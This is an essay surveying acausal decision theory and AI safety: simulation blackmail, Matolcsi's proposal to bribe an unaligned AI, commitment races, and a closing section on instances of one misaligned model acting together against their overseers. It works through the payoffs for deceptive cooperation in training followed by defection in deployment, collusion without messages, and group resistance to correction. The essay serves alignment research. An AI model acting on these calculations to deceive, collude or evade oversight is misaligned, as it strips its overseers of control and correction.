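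Selfishness protects an AI from distant blackmailers who run no simulations, but it makes the AI vulnerable to blackmailers who simulate copies of it, because the AI might be one of the copies whose comfort they control.

An AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe is harder to influence with simulated copies. It can consider which policy would produce the most paperclips if the original and all the copies followed it. Copies that get no paperclips for obeying add nothing to the total, however many there are. A simulator could still offer to make paperclips in return for obedience, but the AI's decision would then depend on how many paperclips were offered rather than on the number of copies.

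### Counting the copies

Suppose an AI gives a 1% chance to a world with one original and 1,000 simulated copies, and a 99% chance to a world with only the original. It can't tell which of these AIs it is. What probability should it give to being one of the copies?

One approach is to weight each world's probability by the number of observers it contains. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes this as the Self-Indication Assumption, which says you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. The 1,000 copies then get a total weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, the original in the same world gets 0.01, and the original in the other world gets 0.99. The chance of being a copy is 10/11, or about 91%.

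The other approach keeps the probabilities of the two worlds at 1% and 99% and divides each evenly among the observers in that world. The chance of being a copy is then 0.01 × 1,000/1,001, or just under 1%.

| | Weighted by observers | Not weighted |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | 90.9% | 0.999% |
| The original, in the world with copies | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| The original, in the world without copies | 9.0% | 99% |

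Suppose that obeying the simulator costs the AI 10 units whether or not it is a copy, and that the simulator will inflict 100 units of harm on any copy that disobeys. Obeying is better if the chance of being a copy is above 10%. An AI that weights worlds by their number of observers expects to lose about 91 units by disobeying, so it obeys. Without that weighting, the AI expects to lose only 1 unit by disobeying, so it ignores the simulator.

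The weighting also determines what an attacker can achieve with more computers. If the AI weights by observers, an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of existing can run a billion copies and raise the AI's estimate of the chance that it is a copy to 99.9%. Without the weighting, that estimate can't exceed one in a million, however many copies the attacker runs. To raise it further, the attacker would have to make its own existence and intentions seem more likely.

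Rejecting the Self-Indication Assumption gives an AI only limited protection. In an example from Bostrom, a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator comes into existence. If every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, the simulator exists in some branch, and simulated observers outnumber the others even if we reject the assumption. If the 1% in the earlier example were the share of branches that contain the copies, the chance of being a copy would again be 10/11. It would also be 10/11 in a single very large universe where 1% of the AIs like ours each have 1,000 copies. ECL requires a universe with a great many other agents, so an AI that takes ECL seriously may already accept much of what the attacker needs it to believe.

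Both calculations assume Elga's principle that, within a given world, an AI should treat itself as equally likely to be any of the observers it can't distinguish from itself. Weatherson rejects this principle in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* He argues that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk, because having no idea which observer you are is different from knowing that the odds are even. He also argues that they tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases.

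Christiano makes a more practical objection in the comments on the Arbital article. An AI that assigned 99.999% probability to being in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes before it revised that estimate. He would call this a failure of learning, because the AI should have learned the pattern by the hundredth time it turned out not to be in a simulation. If the AI makes only a few mistakes, humans can correct them and limit the damage, although the same mistake might occur in all its prediction systems at once.

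The reply on the same page is that the belief may be true. If a superintelligence is running a million copies, a procedure that removes only false beliefs will leave this one in place. I would add that the original learns nothing from its record if the simulator keeps every copy's experience identical to the original's until the decision that matters. Christiano's objection works against simulators who reveal the simulation before then.

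### Whether acausal reasoning is to blame

The choice between losing 10 units and risking 100 requires no acausal reasoning. If the AI is a copy, disobeying causes the simulator to hurt it, so a CDT agent that is unsure whether it is a copy will make the same calculation as an EDT agent and obey at the same odds.

UDT may even protect an AI from this pressure, since a policy of refusing gives simulators less reason to build copies. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on an essay about simulations, thinks CDT agents that respond to simulation arguments could plausibly lose everything to simulators. As with ordinary blackmail, refusal works less well against a simulator that would go ahead anyway.

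Instilling acausal reasoning adds danger mostly by directing an AI's attention to distant agents. To take part in ECL, an AI has to ask which distant agents exist, what they want and how they make decisions, and the attack requires it to ask the same questions. Even training that teaches decision theory without endorsing any view might lead an AI to ask them. A CDT system could also ask them without such training, since the simulation argument is widely known and probably appears in its training data. So the relevant comparison is between an AI that occasionally thinks about simulators and one that developers have encouraged to think about distant agents whenever the stakes are high.

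Yudkowsky advises stopping an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, unless it is meant to act in the world with full autonomy. He also hopes for safeguards that would raise an alarm if the AI began to imagine how those superintelligences might manipulate it. Christiano thinks it is futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can imagine.

Developers could instead let the AI consider the evidence but train it to act as if it were the original. An AI whose goal is to help people outside any simulation would lose little by doing this, since a copy usually can't affect them. The original can, so the AI should choose as the original would even if it is 91% sure that it is a copy. But a simulator could make the copies' choices matter by offering to help or hurt people outside depending on what the copies do. An AI that cares about its own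 reward would have to ignore what it considers the most likely facts about its situation, and it might abandon the policy once it could revise it.

Bostrom doubts that we should treat all such influence as an attack. Powerful civilisations, simulators or other beings may share norms about how newcomers should behave. They could influence regions they don't control by basing what they do in their own regions on how they expect others to act. He argues that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms. An AI that respected them would still have to distinguish a widely shared norm from the wishes of whichever simulator ran the most copies, without being able to observe either.

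### Simulating an AI to save humanity

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) adapts Nelson's idea to use rewards instead of punishments. Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and acquires a large part of the universe, it should simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and watch what the AIs do after taking over.

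An AI passes the test if it lets the humans live freely on Earth and changes its own code so that it will never harm them. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it fails, they stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI that takes over the real Earth would not know whether it was the original or a simulated copy being tested. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if it is the original and gains 10 if it is a copy, so it should spare humanity if the chance of being a copy is above 1/11, or about 9%. At the weighted figure of 91%, sparing humanity is by far the better choice, but at the unweighted 1% it is better only if the reward rises to at least 100 planets. The AI can still take the rest of the universe after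 changing its code.

In the comments, Soares argued that the simulations add nothing to the scheme. Suppose humanity had a 1% chance of success and would give 1,000 copies 10 planets each. An AI that wanted paperclips everywhere could reason that a policy of sparing humans gains it 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 planets on average and loses it 0.99 planets. The totals would be the same if the winners gave all 10,000 planets to one copy, or predicted the AI's behaviour and gave it planets on that basis. If the AI cared instead about its own experiences, weighted by how many copies have them, Soares thinks the scheme would be a threat, which a sane AI would ignore. Matolcsi denies that it is a threat, because even an AI that fails is no worse off than if nobody had simulated it. He accepts that an ideal reasoner might ignore the number of copies, but doubts that the first AI to take over will be an ideal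 reasoner.

Soares at first also thought that the AI would do better to take the whole universe, but partly withdrew this when Greenblatt pointed out that the deal asks for only one planet. He still doubted whether enough humans would survive elsewhere to compensate the AI. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20% of the quantum branches that start from today, because the problem may be so hard that nearly all of them fail. If survival took 75 lucky coin tosses, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would survive, and Soares calculates that the survivors would struggle to secure even one star for the humans in the failed branches, even if they offered everything they had.

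Matolcsi answers that the survivors could come from branches that separated long ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to have thought of the same plan. Soares replies that this wider group would include many more lost civilisations to rescue, but also more survivors to share the burden. The argument depends on the ratio of lost civilisations to survivors, which nobody knows.

Soares changed his mind on another point after he and Matolcsi began working out the terms of a bet. He had argued that the winners would waste resources on imaginary civilisations because they couldn't tell which ones had really existed and failed. He now accepts that this wouldn't stop the trade, partly because the winners could look for real species in their own region that were about to launch a misaligned AI. He still thinks the plan amounts to selling humanity to aliens, who could just as well approach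 the AI openly and buy us. Some might treat us kindly, but others might want us for their own purposes, so he expects the result to be strange rather than good.

Even a successful deal would leave people in danger. Matolcsi concedes that an AI rushing to take over might kill a great many people first, since losing part of its reward would matter less to it than losing the race. Sparing Earth might also delay the AI's expansion into space, and the delay could lose it much more than one planet. He estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, and thinks enough people would contribute for humans to offer more than that. An AI that had already taken over might compete with that offer by running simulations that rewarded its earlier self for ignoring humans, although Matolcsi doubts it would offer as much for Earth as humans would.

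Matolcsi wrote his essay mainly so that a future AI would find it and take it as evidence that people would reward an AI for sparing humanity. This conflicts directly with Yudkowsky's advice to keep AI systems from thinking about minds that might simulate them. Developers also can't know in advance which of their systems will be misaligned. If they train all of them to take simulators seriously, a misaligned one might spare humanity in exchange for 10 planets, but an aligned one might turn against humanity because a different simulator offered it more.

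## Racing to commit and learning too much

Nobody can deter a blackmailer who has already committed to carrying out his threat, and there is no point in threatening a victim who has already committed to refusing, so each side wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the same pressure affects bargaining in general. In a commitment race, each party tries to commit to a demand before the others do, and may do so before thinking it through.

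Kokotajlo calls the agents in these races consequentialists. They choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. A consequentialist gives in when that is its best remaining option, even if someone maliciously arranged things that way. It will also threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Kokotajlo uses the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other must now swerve or crash.

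### Two demands for 60

Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units of a resource. If their demands add up to more than 100, they fight and both get nothing. If neither binds itself in advance, they split the resource equally. An AI that visibly binds itself to demand 60 gets 60, since the other can then choose only between 40 and nothing. The first to commit therefore gains 10 units over an equal split, at the other's expense.

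The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how both AIs could lose. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60%, but needs time to verify what the other has done. If both do this during that delay, neither successor can back down after learning of the other's commitment, and they fight.

Let q be the probability that the other AI binds itself without looking. Binding is worth 60(1 − q) and waiting is worth 40q + 50(1 − q), so binding is better if q is below 20%. Two AIs that each put q at 10% will both bind themselves, expecting 54 units instead of 49, and both will get nothing. Better-informed AIs would do less damage. If each bound itself 20% of the time, neither could gain by changing its policy, and they would fight in only 4% of cases. But estimating q well takes thought, and the race favors agents that commit before doing that thinking.

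An AI could try to avoid the collision by demanding 60 unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would always work. The other AI could exploit the exception by demanding 60 itself, and an AI that foresees this may keep its demand unconditional.

Agents that only want fair treatment can end up in conflict too. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and A can use all of them but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its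 maximum, which is 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B. If A insists on 66.7 and B on 50, each sees the other as the bully. They may not meet until many years later, when neither can change its mind.

### Racing before any contact

In a commitment race, the agent that commits first is the one that does so before learning what the other has committed to, even if it acts later by the clock. An agent can learn of the other's commitment by reasoning alone. Suppose an AI on Earth works out that a distant civilisation has bound itself to demand 60 out of 100 in an acausal bargain. The AI's best reply is to accept 40. If the civilisation foresaw that the AI would reach this conclusion and yield, it had good reason to make the demand. If it had instead foreseen that the AI would bind itself to 60 before considering distant civilisations at all, it would have settled for 40.

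The AI therefore has a reason to commit early in its own thinking, when it knows least. Kokotajlo adds that bluffing is impossible when other agents can follow your reasoning.

This pressure applies only partly to a CDT agent. It would bind itself to influence agents that will examine it later, but it treats predictions that distant agents have already made as fixed. An EDT or FDT agent may also commit because of those predictions. Training a system to follow EDT or FDT could therefore draw it into races with agents that a CDT system would ignore.

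AIs may also be able to make commitments that last much longer than people's. People rarely manage to bind themselves for life, but an AI could do it by changing its code. It could also deploy subagents with instructions that others can inspect. An early AI no wiser than its developers could bind far more capable successors this way, or the developers could do so themselves by building in a rash demand. Kokotajlo worries that an AI with good values might end up fighting other value systems across the universe, with worse results than if we had built a paperclip maximiser.

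An EDT agent might also limit how cooperative its successors can be. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build one that cooperates if its choice is correlated with that of Bob's successor, or one that always keeps its dollar. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either kind, and sees no correlation between what she builds and anything that Bob or his successor does. Nobody will see what she has built. Keeping the dollar therefore saves her $1 whatever Bob's side does, so she builds the successor that always keeps it.

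Finnveden expects this to generalise. An EDT agent that builds successors would want them to benefit the agents it is correlated with at that time, and to ignore any correlations they acquire later. If the first AI to design its own successors follows EDT and is correlated with few other agents, its descendants may keep cooperating with only those few.

### Whether agents would really race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. In the division game, an agent that considers 50 fair could accept a demand for 60 slightly less than five sixths of the time. The other side then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it gains nothing by committing to more. This rule also limits the damage when agents disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, B would accept A's demand for 66.7 just under three quarters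 of the time, so they would fight only about a quarter of the time.

If an opponent has committed anyway, the rule lowers B's expected share from 33.3 to 25 without influencing anyone. An opponent could also adopt a policy of punishing agents that refuse in this way, for the same reason that B adopted the rule.

Kokotajlo agrees that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. He is less confident that we will build such agents, because under standard theories of rational choice the second party should take the 40. Wei Dai, who first described UDT, has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doubts that it has a neat solution. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

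An agent can also try to escape the race by refusing to learn what the other party will do. If a driver in a game of chicken wears a blindfold, throwing out your steering wheel won't influence her. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist acausal influence by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and conceded that the races might remain a serious problem. In any case, refusing to look is itself a commitment to act on what you already believe, and two blindfolded drivers can still crash.

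Kokotajlo argues that AIs may not avoid threats and costly fights just because these are fairly rare in human society. People worry about their reputations and about retaliation. A powerful AI may be harder to punish, and may not expect to meet many others that would exploit a reputation for weakness. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

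Commitment races may not arise in ECL, where agents needn't predict one another or respond to one another's commitments. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which gives it a reason not to race. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that the other AI will bind itself if the first does, but only a 10% chance if the first waits. Binding itself is then worth 60 × 0.8 = 48 units, compared with 49 for waiting. If the two choices weren't correlated, the chance would stay at 10% and binding itself would be worth 60 × 0.9 = 54. Finnveden suggests that ECL could discourage premature commitments for this reason, but also thinks careless reasoning about ECL could encourage them.

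This seems to me the best reason to think acausal reasoning would reduce the danger. But it applies to agents that think about their similarity to others, and an agent that thinks about who might be predicting it has the opposite incentive. It would be hard to train a system to reason about similarity without also making it better at reasoning about predictors. Some advocates of ECL also want agents to commit to it early, because their influence over others may shrink as they learn more.

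### When knowledge destroys a bargain

Learning more usually helps an agent decide, but it can ruin agreements that depend on uncertainty. Chi Nguyen gives the example of risk pooling, in which people agree to share any loss that one of them suffers.

Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 each, and a coin toss will decide which of them loses everything. They can agree in advance that the winner will give the loser $50. If each values an amount of money at its square root, $100 is worth 10, $50 is worth about 7.1 and $0 is worth 0. The agreement guarantees each of them about 7.1. Without it, each has an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5.

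Now suppose Alice finds out how the coin will land before she signs. If Bob is going to lose, she refuses to sign. If she is going to lose, she signs and takes $50 from him.

| | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows, and they agree to share | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Alice finds out secretly | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Bob knows that Alice has found out | 5 | 5 |

If Bob knows that Alice has found out who will pay, he won't sign, because she would sign only if it was him. In ordinary life, Alice might hope to keep her knowledge secret. Nguyen thinks secrecy would be very difficult in acausal cooperation, and a partner that models Alice's reasoning in detail might well foresee that she would look. Both could then lose the agreement just because she was curious.

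Distant civilisations might want similar insurance. In Finnveden's version, two agents each have a 50% chance of gaining power. They would like to agree that if only one succeeds, it will do something for the other's values. Once they know which of them has power, the powerful one no longer has a selfish reason to agree. An AI that first considers such a bargain after taking over the Earth has learned too much about its own position.

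Another problem is that EDT agents can influence only what they haven't yet learned. Finnveden measures Alice's influence over Bob as the probability that he cooperates if she does, minus the probability that he cooperates if she doesn't. Suppose each can cooperate by paying $1 to send the other $3, and these probabilities are 80% and 30%. Her influence is 0.5, so paying gains her an average of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once she has seen what Bob did, both probabilities are 100% or both are 0%, so her influence is zero and paying just costs her $1. An EDT agent that learns what distant agents have done therefore loses its reason to cooperate with them.

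Some evidence is harmless or even useful to such an agent. Suppose a cheap test would show whether Alice and Bob's influence over each other is 0.5 or 0.1, and both results are equally likely. Without the test, their expected influence is 0.3, and each would lose an average of $0.10 by paying. If both take the test and pay only when it shows 0.5, each gains an average of $0.25, less the cost of the test. The test doesn't change their influence on average, whereas seeing the other's choice always reduces it to zero.

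Finnveden concludes that agents in the same position will seek this sort of evidence if they have to give up little enough to get it. But he assumes that no agent can observe anything that would help it predict another's choice. Commitment races depend on such predictions, so his conclusion may not hold in them.

Finnveden writes in the Forethought article that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, could quickly increase our knowledge of distant civilisations. He thinks it could be wise to work out beforehand which information to welcome and which to treat with caution.

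### What updatelessness solves

UDT offers a way to keep the insurance. An updateless Alice follows the policy that looked best before she learned how the coin would land. Sharing was worth 7.1 and not sharing was worth 5, so she shares even if she knows she will win. Bob can then make the agreement with her even after she has looked, provided he can tell she is updateless. For the same reason, an updateless agent can keep cooperating with others after seeing what they did.

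Updatelessness helps much less with commitment races. According to Kokotajlo, becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, and consequentialists have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

The agent's policy also depends on its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything. Suppose an AI's prior estimate of q is 5%, so it adopts a policy of demanding 60 whatever the other side does. It then meets an AI that has also committed to demanding 60. An agent that updated on this would accept 40. The updateless AI sticks to its demand because, given its prior, a policy of yielding seemed likely to invite such demands. If the other AI reasons the same way, they fight, even though both have learned that 5% was a bad estimate in this case.

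There is no agreed way to choose a better prior. An AI system gets most of its early beliefs from its training data, and nobody selects that data to make it bargain sensibly. If the system became updateless at that stage, accidents in the data could determine how it bargained with every agent it later met.

It is also unclear which earlier state of knowledge an updateless agent should decide from. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a certain digit of pi instead of a coin. It rewards would-be payers if the digit is even, but the digit is odd, so it asks you for $100. If you decide from what you knew before calculating the digit, even and odd seem equally likely, so you pay, but if you decide from what you knew afterward, you keep your money. Unlike a coin flip, though, the digit could never have come out differently, and a better mathematician might never have been uncertain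 about it.

The more of its knowledge an agent ignores when choosing a policy, the more possibilities it can insure itself against. But if it ignores too much, it will know too little about other agents to choose a sensible policy. It also has to decide how long to think before it commits, and further thought may reveal commitments that others have already made. Finnveden says in the Forethought article that UDT is far from solving the problem of learning too much. He mentions one possible improvement, open-minded updatelessness, which would let an agent revise its policy when it becomes aware of possibilities it had not considered.

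### Delaying the subject

As a simpler precaution, Finnveden has also suggested keeping early AI systems away from such questions until both people and AIs can handle them better. This conflicts with the advocates' argument that developers should influence AI systems' decision theories soon, before an accidental leaning becomes permanent. Both proposals respond to the fear that early mistakes will last, but the advocates want to correct an early system's views, while the precaution would stop it from acting on views that nobody yet knows how to correct.

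In the division game, an AI that waits gets at least 40 units, while one that binds itself may get nothing. The case for waiting is stronger if fighting is worse than getting nothing. If each AI would lose 150 units in a fight, an AI would do better by binding itself only if q were below 5%. But waiting is worse if others can bind themselves to larger demands, because an AI that has waited gets only 10 units when the other demands 90.

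Delay could also prevent useful commitments, such as surrogate goals, which may have to come before any other commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that training meant to protect such options could backfire by making an AI wait too long to make commitments that would support them.

It may also be impossible to keep the subject from a capable system, as Christiano argued about simulations. Nguyen suggests exposing AIs to difficult philosophical topics during training, possibly including acausal interactions, so that they don't first encounter these topics after deployment. She would also like AIs to get better at recognising information that could harm them. An AI that had never thought about acausal bargaining would have little idea which information to avoid.

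Kokotajlo has suggested a compromise in which an AI first studies bargaining in general, looking for strategies that work well against many kinds of opponent, and puts off thinking about what particular adversaries are likely to commit to. The AI would have to recognise when this general study was turning into a model of a particular adversary, and stop before it learned what that adversary had demanded.

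Developers could also discourage hasty commitments without teaching any decision theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. A model could learn to leave such decisions to humans whether it favoured CDT, EDT or neither. The humans would still have to resist the same pressure to commit first, especially if they believed a rival's AI was about to commit.

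## Instances of one model acting together against their overseers

Blackmail, simulations and commitment races mostly involve agents with different goals, but acausal reasoning has its strongest effect between near-identical agents. An AI system is most similar to other instances of the same model, and developers may run thousands of them. If the model is misaligned, its instances may work together against their overseers, even if they cannot communicate.

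### A joint act without messages

Suppose each instance of a misaligned model must decide on its own whether to join the others in acting against their overseers. Joining is worth 10 to an instance if enough others join and −5 if not. Staying out is worth 0. Each instance thinks there is a 20% chance that enough others will join.

A CDT instance treats the 20% chance that the others join as fixed. Joining is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so it stays out. An EDT instance uses the probability that the others join given that it joins. Suppose this is 60%, since the instances have the same weights and face the same choice. Joining is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so it joins. The instances don't need to communicate or plan beforehand.

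A CDT instance and an EDT instance can agree on all the facts and still act differently. If each instance has a 20% chance of joining, and the chance that enough others join is 60% when it joins and 10% when it stays out, the overall chance that enough others join is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%. Joining is worthwhile if the chance that enough others join is above one third. The CDT instance uses the overall 20%, so it stays out, while the EDT instance uses the 60%, so it joins. They would act alike if both figures were above one third or both were below it.

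FDT protects an agent from some kinds of blackmail, but it would not help the overseers here. If the instances are exact copies that follow FDT, each one compares the outcome if all of them join with the outcome if none do, and joins to get the full payoff of 10.

Acausal reasoning makes an even bigger difference if success would also benefit the instances that stayed out, as it might if they all wanted the same outcome. A CDT instance then expects 0.2 × 10 = 2 from staying out and −2 from joining. However likely the others are to act, it never does better by joining unless its own participation might tip the balance, because it can share the benefit without taking the risk. An EDT instance expects 4 from joining and only 0.1 × 10 = 1 from staying out, so it joins. Free-riding would hold back a group of CDT agents, but it need not hold back copies that treat their own free-riding as evidence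 that the others will free-ride too.

### An agent that believes it is alone

One proposal would make an agent ignore even its ordinary causal influence on others. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) wanted to stop AI systems from deceiving their overseers. Because deception is hard to define, they looked for a broader property that would rule it out, and settled on a form of myopia in which the agent takes the best option now instead of waiting for a later opportunity.

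Like a CDT agent, an LCDT (Lonely CDT) agent starts from a causal model, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The diagram has to mark which points are decisions by agents. Before it chooses, the agent deletes the last arrow on every path from its own decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It predicts those other decisions from its prior expectation about its own choice, then chooses as a CDT agent would in the edited model. It edits the model only when it makes a decision, so it can still learn how its actions affect people.

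Shimi and Hubinger test the design on small problems. In one, an agent earns a point each time it matches a human's action. But if it fails to match in every early round, the human will copy it in a final round worth more than all the points it gave up. CDT and EDT agents fail the early rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent does not believe its failures can influence the human, so it tries to match every time.

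In another problem, the agent cannot tell whether it is in training, with an overseer present, or in deployment, with none. If it defects in training, it earns 1 and the game ends. If it cooperates, it moves on to deployment, where defecting earns 4. With one stage of each, an agent that defects with probability d earns d + 4d(1 − d) on average. This is highest when d is 62.5%, so the agent gains by sometimes cooperating in training in order to defect later. An LCDT agent believes that it cannot influence the overseer, so it considers only what it would gain in deployment and always defects. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a success because developers would see the agent defect during training.

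An LCDT agent also has no incentive to rewrite itself, since it believes that doing so cannot affect its later decisions. Weaker versions of the design lose these benefits. If the agent is allowed to consider its influence on just one further decision, it behaves deceptively in the matching game.

LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent cannot even ask someone to open a door, because it does not believe that asking would change what the person does. For the same reason, if a human scores its answers, it is indifferent between good and bad answers. Shimi and Hubinger would therefore use it to simulate people. Their main example is a person who can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. The agent earns its reward by matching what that person would say, which does not require it to influence her.

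Later work has applied myopia to training. Filan (2025) interviews David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA, a method that trains a system to choose each action based on a human's immediate judgement of whether it is good. This is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step schemes that earn undeserved reward. But shortening an agent's plans does not stop it from treating its copies' choices as linked to its own. If the joint act needed only one step, a short-sighted EDT instance would still join it.

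### Objections to LCDT

In the joint-act example, LCDT adds little to CDT. The instances do not affect one another, so LCDT has no arrows to delete. An LCDT instance therefore uses the same 20% chance as a CDT instance, and it too would join if it put that chance above a third. LCDT would make a difference if the instances could communicate, because an LCDT instance would see no reason to recruit others.

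Shimi and Hubinger describe a similar gap, in which an LCDT agent might start building a paperclip factory if its prior was that its later self would probably continue the work. Instances at different times would then be acting together, and this would require only that expectation. A commenter on the post suggested setting the prior so that the agent always expects to do nothing from then on. The agent would then make no long plans, but it would also have no reason to gather information or think a problem through in stages.

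The edited model can also be incoherent. Another commenter imagines an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn a kite that somebody is flying. The agent has to assume that the fire will not change what the flyer does next, so it may be almost certain that the kite is gone and still expect him to steer it left. Hubinger accepts this because the agent uses the distorted model only to choose actions and keeps an accurate one for learning.

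The same commenter pointed out that such an agent would accept any amount of harm to people, as long as it reached them through agents' decisions, in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes its later self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger replied that it would do this in training too, where developers could correct it. LCDT would not make the agent aligned, but developers could trust that its good behaviour in training was not a trick.

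An agent can also harm people without changing their decisions. If it knows which of two buttons you will press, it can swap what the buttons do. Someone replied on the page that an LCDT agent would see no reason to hide the swap. The commenter agreed, but added that the agent would see no reason to reveal it either.

The result depends on which parts of the diagram the AI labels as agents. An AI that modeled a person as a mass of neurons, or another instance of itself as a program on a chip, could set out to influence either without regarding it as an agent. Shimi and Hubinger hope that a model would learn the concept of an agent from human writing, and would apply it broadly if it imitated people, who tend to see things as agents readily. Nobody has shown that a trained model would reliably label its own copies as agents.

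LCDT also leaves an agent open to pressure from simulated copies. If the simulator rewards the copies through a program too simple to count as an agent, LCDT does not delete the causal link between the action and the reward.

### Training towards CDT

Developers could instead settle for ordinary CDT. In their Manifund proposal, Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen acknowledge that AI companies might train towards CDT to make their systems easier to control. They think this could be compatible with their aims if developers did it only for specific systems, but they expect developers would not take the necessary care by default.

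Developers could instil causal decision theory (CDT) only in the systems that could do the most harm by acting together, and leave other systems free to reason about distant agents. This would be harder if the systems shared a base model or if one helped to train another, because a leaning towards CDT could spread between them. Training done for other purposes may also shift models towards CDT.

The researchers find CDT agents exploitable and think these agents would also be worse at cooperating, both with distant agents and with agents they can affect directly. Developers who chose CDT to protect against instances acting together would give up some cooperation, so it matters how much protection they would get.

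### How CDT agents can coordinate

In the original example, where only those who join can gain, a CDT instance joins if it thinks the probability that the others will join is more than one-third. If all the instances expect the others to join, they all join, and if they all expect the others to stay out, they all stay out. In either case, they have no reason to change their behaviour. Because the instances have had the same training, they may well form the same expectation, but CDT does not determine which one.

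An instance's inclination can also reinforce itself by changing what the instance expects its copies to do. Suppose a CDT instance notices, before it decides, that it is inclined to join, which is evidence that its copies are too. A CDT agent doesn't choose an act for the news it would bring, but it can use evidence it already has to estimate what others will do. If the instance raises its estimate from 20% to 60%, CDT recommends joining. If it instead notices an inclination to stay out and lowers its estimate to 10%, CDT recommends staying out.

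CDT therefore gives overseers less protection than the first calculation suggests. It protects them better when success would benefit everyone, because each CDT instance would then prefer to leave the risk to the others.

Even that advantage disappears if each instance cares enough about a shared goal and its own contribution makes success more likely. Suppose each instance assigns success a utility of 1,000, each participant adds one percentage point to the chance of success, and joining itself has a utility of −5. Joining then raises an instance's expected utility by 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 5, whatever the others do, so every CDT instance joins without considering whether its choice is correlated with anyone else's.

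Repeated contact gives CDT agents another way to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. CDT agents that meet only once both defect. If the game repeats forever, each can cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever.

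Let γ be the value of the next round's payoffs relative to this round's. Lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is better whenever γ is above one third. But permanent defection is also stable, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on it in experiments. They also describe work on social networks in which everyone could sustain cooperation before a small change in conditions and no one could after it. If overseers rely on CDT agents not to cooperate with each other, a minor change could lead the agents to start cooperating.

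Agents that can read one another's code can cooperate even if they interact only once. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, they get 3 each, and a player that switched to any other program would get at most 1. CDT agents could adopt the program for ordinary causal reasons, because the other player reads it before acting. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this arrangement too fragile to be very useful in practice, since agents from different developers will have different code. This fragility is much less of an obstacle for instances of a single model.

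Agents that can communicate do not need to infer anything from their similarity to coordinate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages, so the incident is not evidence of acausal coordination.

Instances can also misbehave together without coordinating. Anderson argues that when something in one instance's surroundings leads it to act badly, others are likely to do the same, especially if they share an environment. A decision theory would not prevent this, because none of the instances has to consider what the others will do. Anderson thinks AI companies still underestimate the danger. He also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group.

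Training towards CDT would therefore block only one way for the instances to act together. It would matter most if they could not communicate, did not expect one another to act, and each preferred to let the others take the risk. Nobody knows how often misaligned instances would be in that position.

### Conflict between CDT agents

Agents that cannot cooperate against their overseers may also be unable to avoid conflict with one another. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. If lower payoffs meant more damage from a fight between the copies, the people around them might be harmed too.

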